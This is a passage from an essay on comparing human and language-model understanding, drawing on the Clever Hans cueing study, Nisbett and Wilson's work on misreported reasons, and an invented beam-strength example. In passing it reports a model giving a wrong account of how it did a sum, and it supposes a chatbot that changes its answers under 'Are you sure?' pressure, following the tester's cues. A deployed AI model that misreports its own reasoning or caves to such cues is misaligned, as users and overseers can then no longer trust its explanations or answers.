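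Irrelevant information distracts people too. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) cites the flanker task, in which people respond to a target while trying to ignore the items around it. More distractors make them slower and less accurate. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), 201 people read passages and answered questions about them. Interfering material lowered their accuracy by 5.2 points, and restating information raised it by 10.6. These passages are too different from Golsefid's arithmetic problems, so we can't rank people and models by how much their accuracy dropped.

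*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems in which the number of people affects the answer and reworded them so that it didn't. For example, the length of a song doesn't depend on the size of the choir. Claude 3's score fell from 62 to 22 per cent, while people found the new problems easier. Over half of the models' errors came from using the number of people anyway. This is much better evidence of recitation than a drop that people share, though the models tested are now old.

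### The reasons people give

People can also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added 36 and 59. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everybody denied that it had affected their choice.

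In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. That pair was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Pairs like this doubled how often students gave the intended word, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had given that answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said, for example, that their mothers used Tide.

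Nisbett and Wilson mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't tell us how often people misreport their reasons in general. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that people in the stocking experiment didn't know what caused their decision, which isn't the same as being unable to observe themselves deciding. If this is right, the experiment is an imperfect comparison for the model's account of how it did the sum, because the model misdescribed its own procedure rather than just overlooking an outside influence.

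Understanding can't require a correct report of one's own thinking. An engineer may believe she suspected rot because she smelled damp, when in fact it was because a colleague had mentioned another rotten bridge that morning. She can still explain why rot made this bridge collapse. The criterion of giving reasons is about that explanation, while a tester who asks "How did you work that out?" is asking about her thinking.

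### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. The paper gives the example of babies, who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. When psychologists showed babies a puppet show in which an object floated unsupported, the babies stared longer, as if surprised, which suggests they know something about gravity that their play doesn't show. Adults struggle with a sentence like "The plank the carpenter the council hired replaced broke" because they run out of memory, even though they know the grammar.

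Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that a vision program calls it a dog and people notice nothing. When the program had to look through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool it were larger, and people who glimpsed the picture often saw a dog too.
- Give people the machine's limits. A program that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
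- Fit the task to each. Researchers who study how animals learn from rewards give rats water and adults money, because dollars would teach a rat nothing.

When people and language models take the same test, differences in instructions, practice, time and tools can all affect the comparison. Chinchilla, one of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, went from heavily biased to almost perfect on their easiest task after seeing a few worked examples, so a tester who gives examples only to people, or only to the model, will get a misleading result. Time also made a difference to people. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the card problem, beat chance when the rule was realistic. The answer format differed too. People clicked on one card at a time and then confirmed their choice, while the models had to name both cards and could not revise their answer.

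The choice of people also matters. The study with the interfering passages began with 241 participants and excluded 40 who had failed an attention check, which is sensible for studying memory. But a tester who excludes careless people and counts every careless slip by a model is comparing people at their best with the model's average performance. For questions about beams, she should also recruit people who understand beams. Passers-by might do worse than the chatbot, but that wouldn't show that either understands beams.

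A defender of an AI system can misuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming every failure on performance. That explanation is useful only if it predicts how the system will do once the obstacle is removed. Firestone describes several vision networks that could learn to tell whether one shape was inside another but hardly beat chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurry vision or a restricted set of labels couldn't explain this, so he concluded that the difference between the networks and people went deeper. Similarly, if a chatbot does badly on a long problem, a tester can shorten the problem, supply a calculator and ask again. If the chatbot still fails, she has less reason to think it had the knowledge.

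### Clever Hans

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and credit understanding where a cue produced the answers. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to count, read and do sums by tapping his hoof. His owner, von Osten, believed in his abilities and rewarded him with bread and carrots. *Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes how Pfungst discovered the cue Hans was using.

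Pfungst alternated between questions whose answers the questioner knew and questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98 per cent of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8 per cent of 49 tests when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to Hans that the other couldn't hear. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the questions knowing the answers. Because the two kinds of question alternated, the horse's tiredness or bad mood couldn't explain the difference.

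Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the tests in which he could still see the questioner and in 6 per cent of those in which he certainly couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so their discomfort didn't explain the wrong answers. The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements deliberately, which let him control the tapping, and by suppressing them, which produced wrong answers.

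Cues in a typed conversation can work the same way as head movements. If a tester asks "Are you sure?" only when the chatbot is wrong, the chatbot can reach the right answer by changing its reply whenever she asks, just as Hans kept tapping until somebody's head moved. She will then think that it corrects its own errors. She can prevent this by asking the question equally often after right answers, or by having somebody who doesn't know the answers run the conversation.

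Hans was perceptive enough to notice movements so small that people who watched Pfungst work with him, without knowing what to look for, never saw them. His admirers mistook his responses to people's posture for a grasp of arithmetic.

### When a test for people doesn't suit a model

A driving test can be short because people who can park, turn and stop at a red light can nearly always do the rest of what driving requires. A model's abilities may not be linked in the same way, so a test that is valid for people may not be valid for it. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, questions that reveal understanding of a concept in people also reveal it in models if both can misunderstand the concept in the same ways.

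This condition is stricter than necessary. The test will still work on a model that has strange misunderstandings of its own, as long as none of them would let it answer all the questions correctly. Testers can check this by giving many models both the short test and a much longer set of varied tasks. If the models that pass the short test also do well on the longer set, the short test works for those models, even if they occasionally make odd mistakes.

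Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar doubt about stories that test whether someone can track other people's beliefs. On a set that researchers wrote from scratch in 2024, GPT-4 scored about 10 points below people on every task. Keller and Eisenmann also cite a reply to the doubt, that this ability appears differently across cultures and in people with different neurological conditions, so a model might have it in an unfamiliar form. The reply is a fair warning against expecting a model to make the same mistakes as people. But anyone who claims that a model has the ability in another form still has to say what the model can do with it.

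Equal scores can also hide different mistakes. Suppose a chatbot and a student each get 80 per cent of the same questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the questions. If they actually match on 80 per cent, one can measure how far this exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A value of 0 means they match no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. At 0.375, some questions are hard for both, but on many others only one of them is wrong. The tester should look at these, because a question that only the chatbot gets wrong may reveal a shortcut that people don't use.

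### An invented case

The chatbot from the earlier example scored 92 per cent on the original questions about beams and 80 per cent on the variants. Suppose a class of engineering students takes the same test under the same conditions, and its score falls from 90 per cent to 80. Suppose also that researchers trace 50 of the chatbot's correct answers and find that 35 came mainly from a general method that works out strength from width and depth, and 15 mainly from recall. These figures and those that follow are invented.

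The chatbot's score dropped 12 points, barely more than the students' 10. If such a drop proved that the chatbot didn't understand beams, it would prove nearly the same about the students. But the tester should still check which questions each got wrong. If the students went wrong on awkward numbers, and the chatbot on questions that resembled a famous textbook problem, the similar drops have different causes.

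Now she has to judge one answer. She told the chatbot that a footbridge could hold ninety people when new and that its beams have since lost a third of their width, then asked whether fifty people can stand on it. It replied that they can, because two-thirds of the strength is left, enough for sixty. Nobody has traced this answer. She asks more questions and goes through the five criteria.

| Criterion | What she finds | Verdict |
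|---|---|---|
| Extension to new cases | It is right about nine of ten new bridges with other widths and depths | Met, for bridges like these |
| Correction of errors | It changes its answer when she says that the rot took depth instead of width, but also gives way in three of ten conversations when she only asks "Are you sure?" | Partly met |
| Drawing consequences | It says that neither this bridge nor an identical one could hold seventy | Met |
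| Giving reasons | It says that strength is proportional to width, and changes its verdict to "unsafe" when half the width has gone | Met |
| A suitable inner model | The general method produced 35 of the 50 answers that researchers traced, but they haven't traced this one | Undecided |

If understanding is an ability, the chatbot has a good deal of it, with a weakness for pressure that some students share. It is less certain that it used the ability for this answer. Going by the traced answers, the chance that it used the general method was 70 per cent before she asked anything else. Her follow-up questions raise this figure, but not as far as one might think, because a chatbot that recalled the first answer could still calculate the later ones. Suppose results as good as these would follow 90 per cent of calculated answers and 40 per cent of recalled ones. The chance that it calculated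 this answer is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.63}{0.75} = 0.84$$

Researchers could get better evidence by tracing how the answer was produced and altering the width represented inside the chatbot. If the verdict changed as they predicted, the chatbot would also pass the test for an inner model. Someone who thinks that understanding requires such a model would then have good reason to say that the answer showed understanding. Searle would still disagree, because he thinks that no program's workings are enough for understanding.

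This verdict wouldn't cover the chatbot as a whole. Its answer to the textbook question might be one of the 15 it recalled, even though it used the same weights and the same confident tone. That answer would be mechanical in the rote sense, but the answer about width would still be a calculation. A claim about the system needs a sample of answers and a stated range. If the researchers chose the 50 at random, the tester can estimate from 35 out of 50 that the general method produces between about 57 and 83 per cent of the chatbot's correct answers to questions like these. The estimate wouldn't apply to questions about steel bridges.

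### How much evidence to demand

Whether 84 per cent is enough depends on what somebody wants to do with the verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that the chatbot used its understanding of beams. Let $L$ be the cost of relying on the answer when it didn't, and $M$ the cost of rejecting the answer when it did. Relying on it is the better choice if the expected cost of doing so is smaller, $(1-p)L < pM$, which means

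$$p > \frac{L}{L + M}$$

A student who wants a hint for her homework loses about as much by ignoring a good hint as by following a bad one, so she needs only $p > 0.5$, and 84 per cent is enough. For an official deciding whether to let fifty people onto a real bridge, a collapse might be 999 times as bad as turning them away for no reason, so he would need 99.9 per cent. More conversation with the chatbot is unlikely to make him that confident, and sending an engineer to measure the beams would be quicker. The formula is too strict in treating every recalled answer as harmful, since recalled answers are often right.

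The high stakes affect how certain he should be before he relies on the chatbot's answer, but they don't make the answer any more mechanical. They can also lower the certainty he needs. If the chatbot had said that the bridge was unsafe, ignoring a sound warning could kill people, while heeding a bad one would spoil an afternoon. If the first mistake would be 99 times as bad as the second, he should get people off the bridge when there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the chatbot knew what it was talking about.
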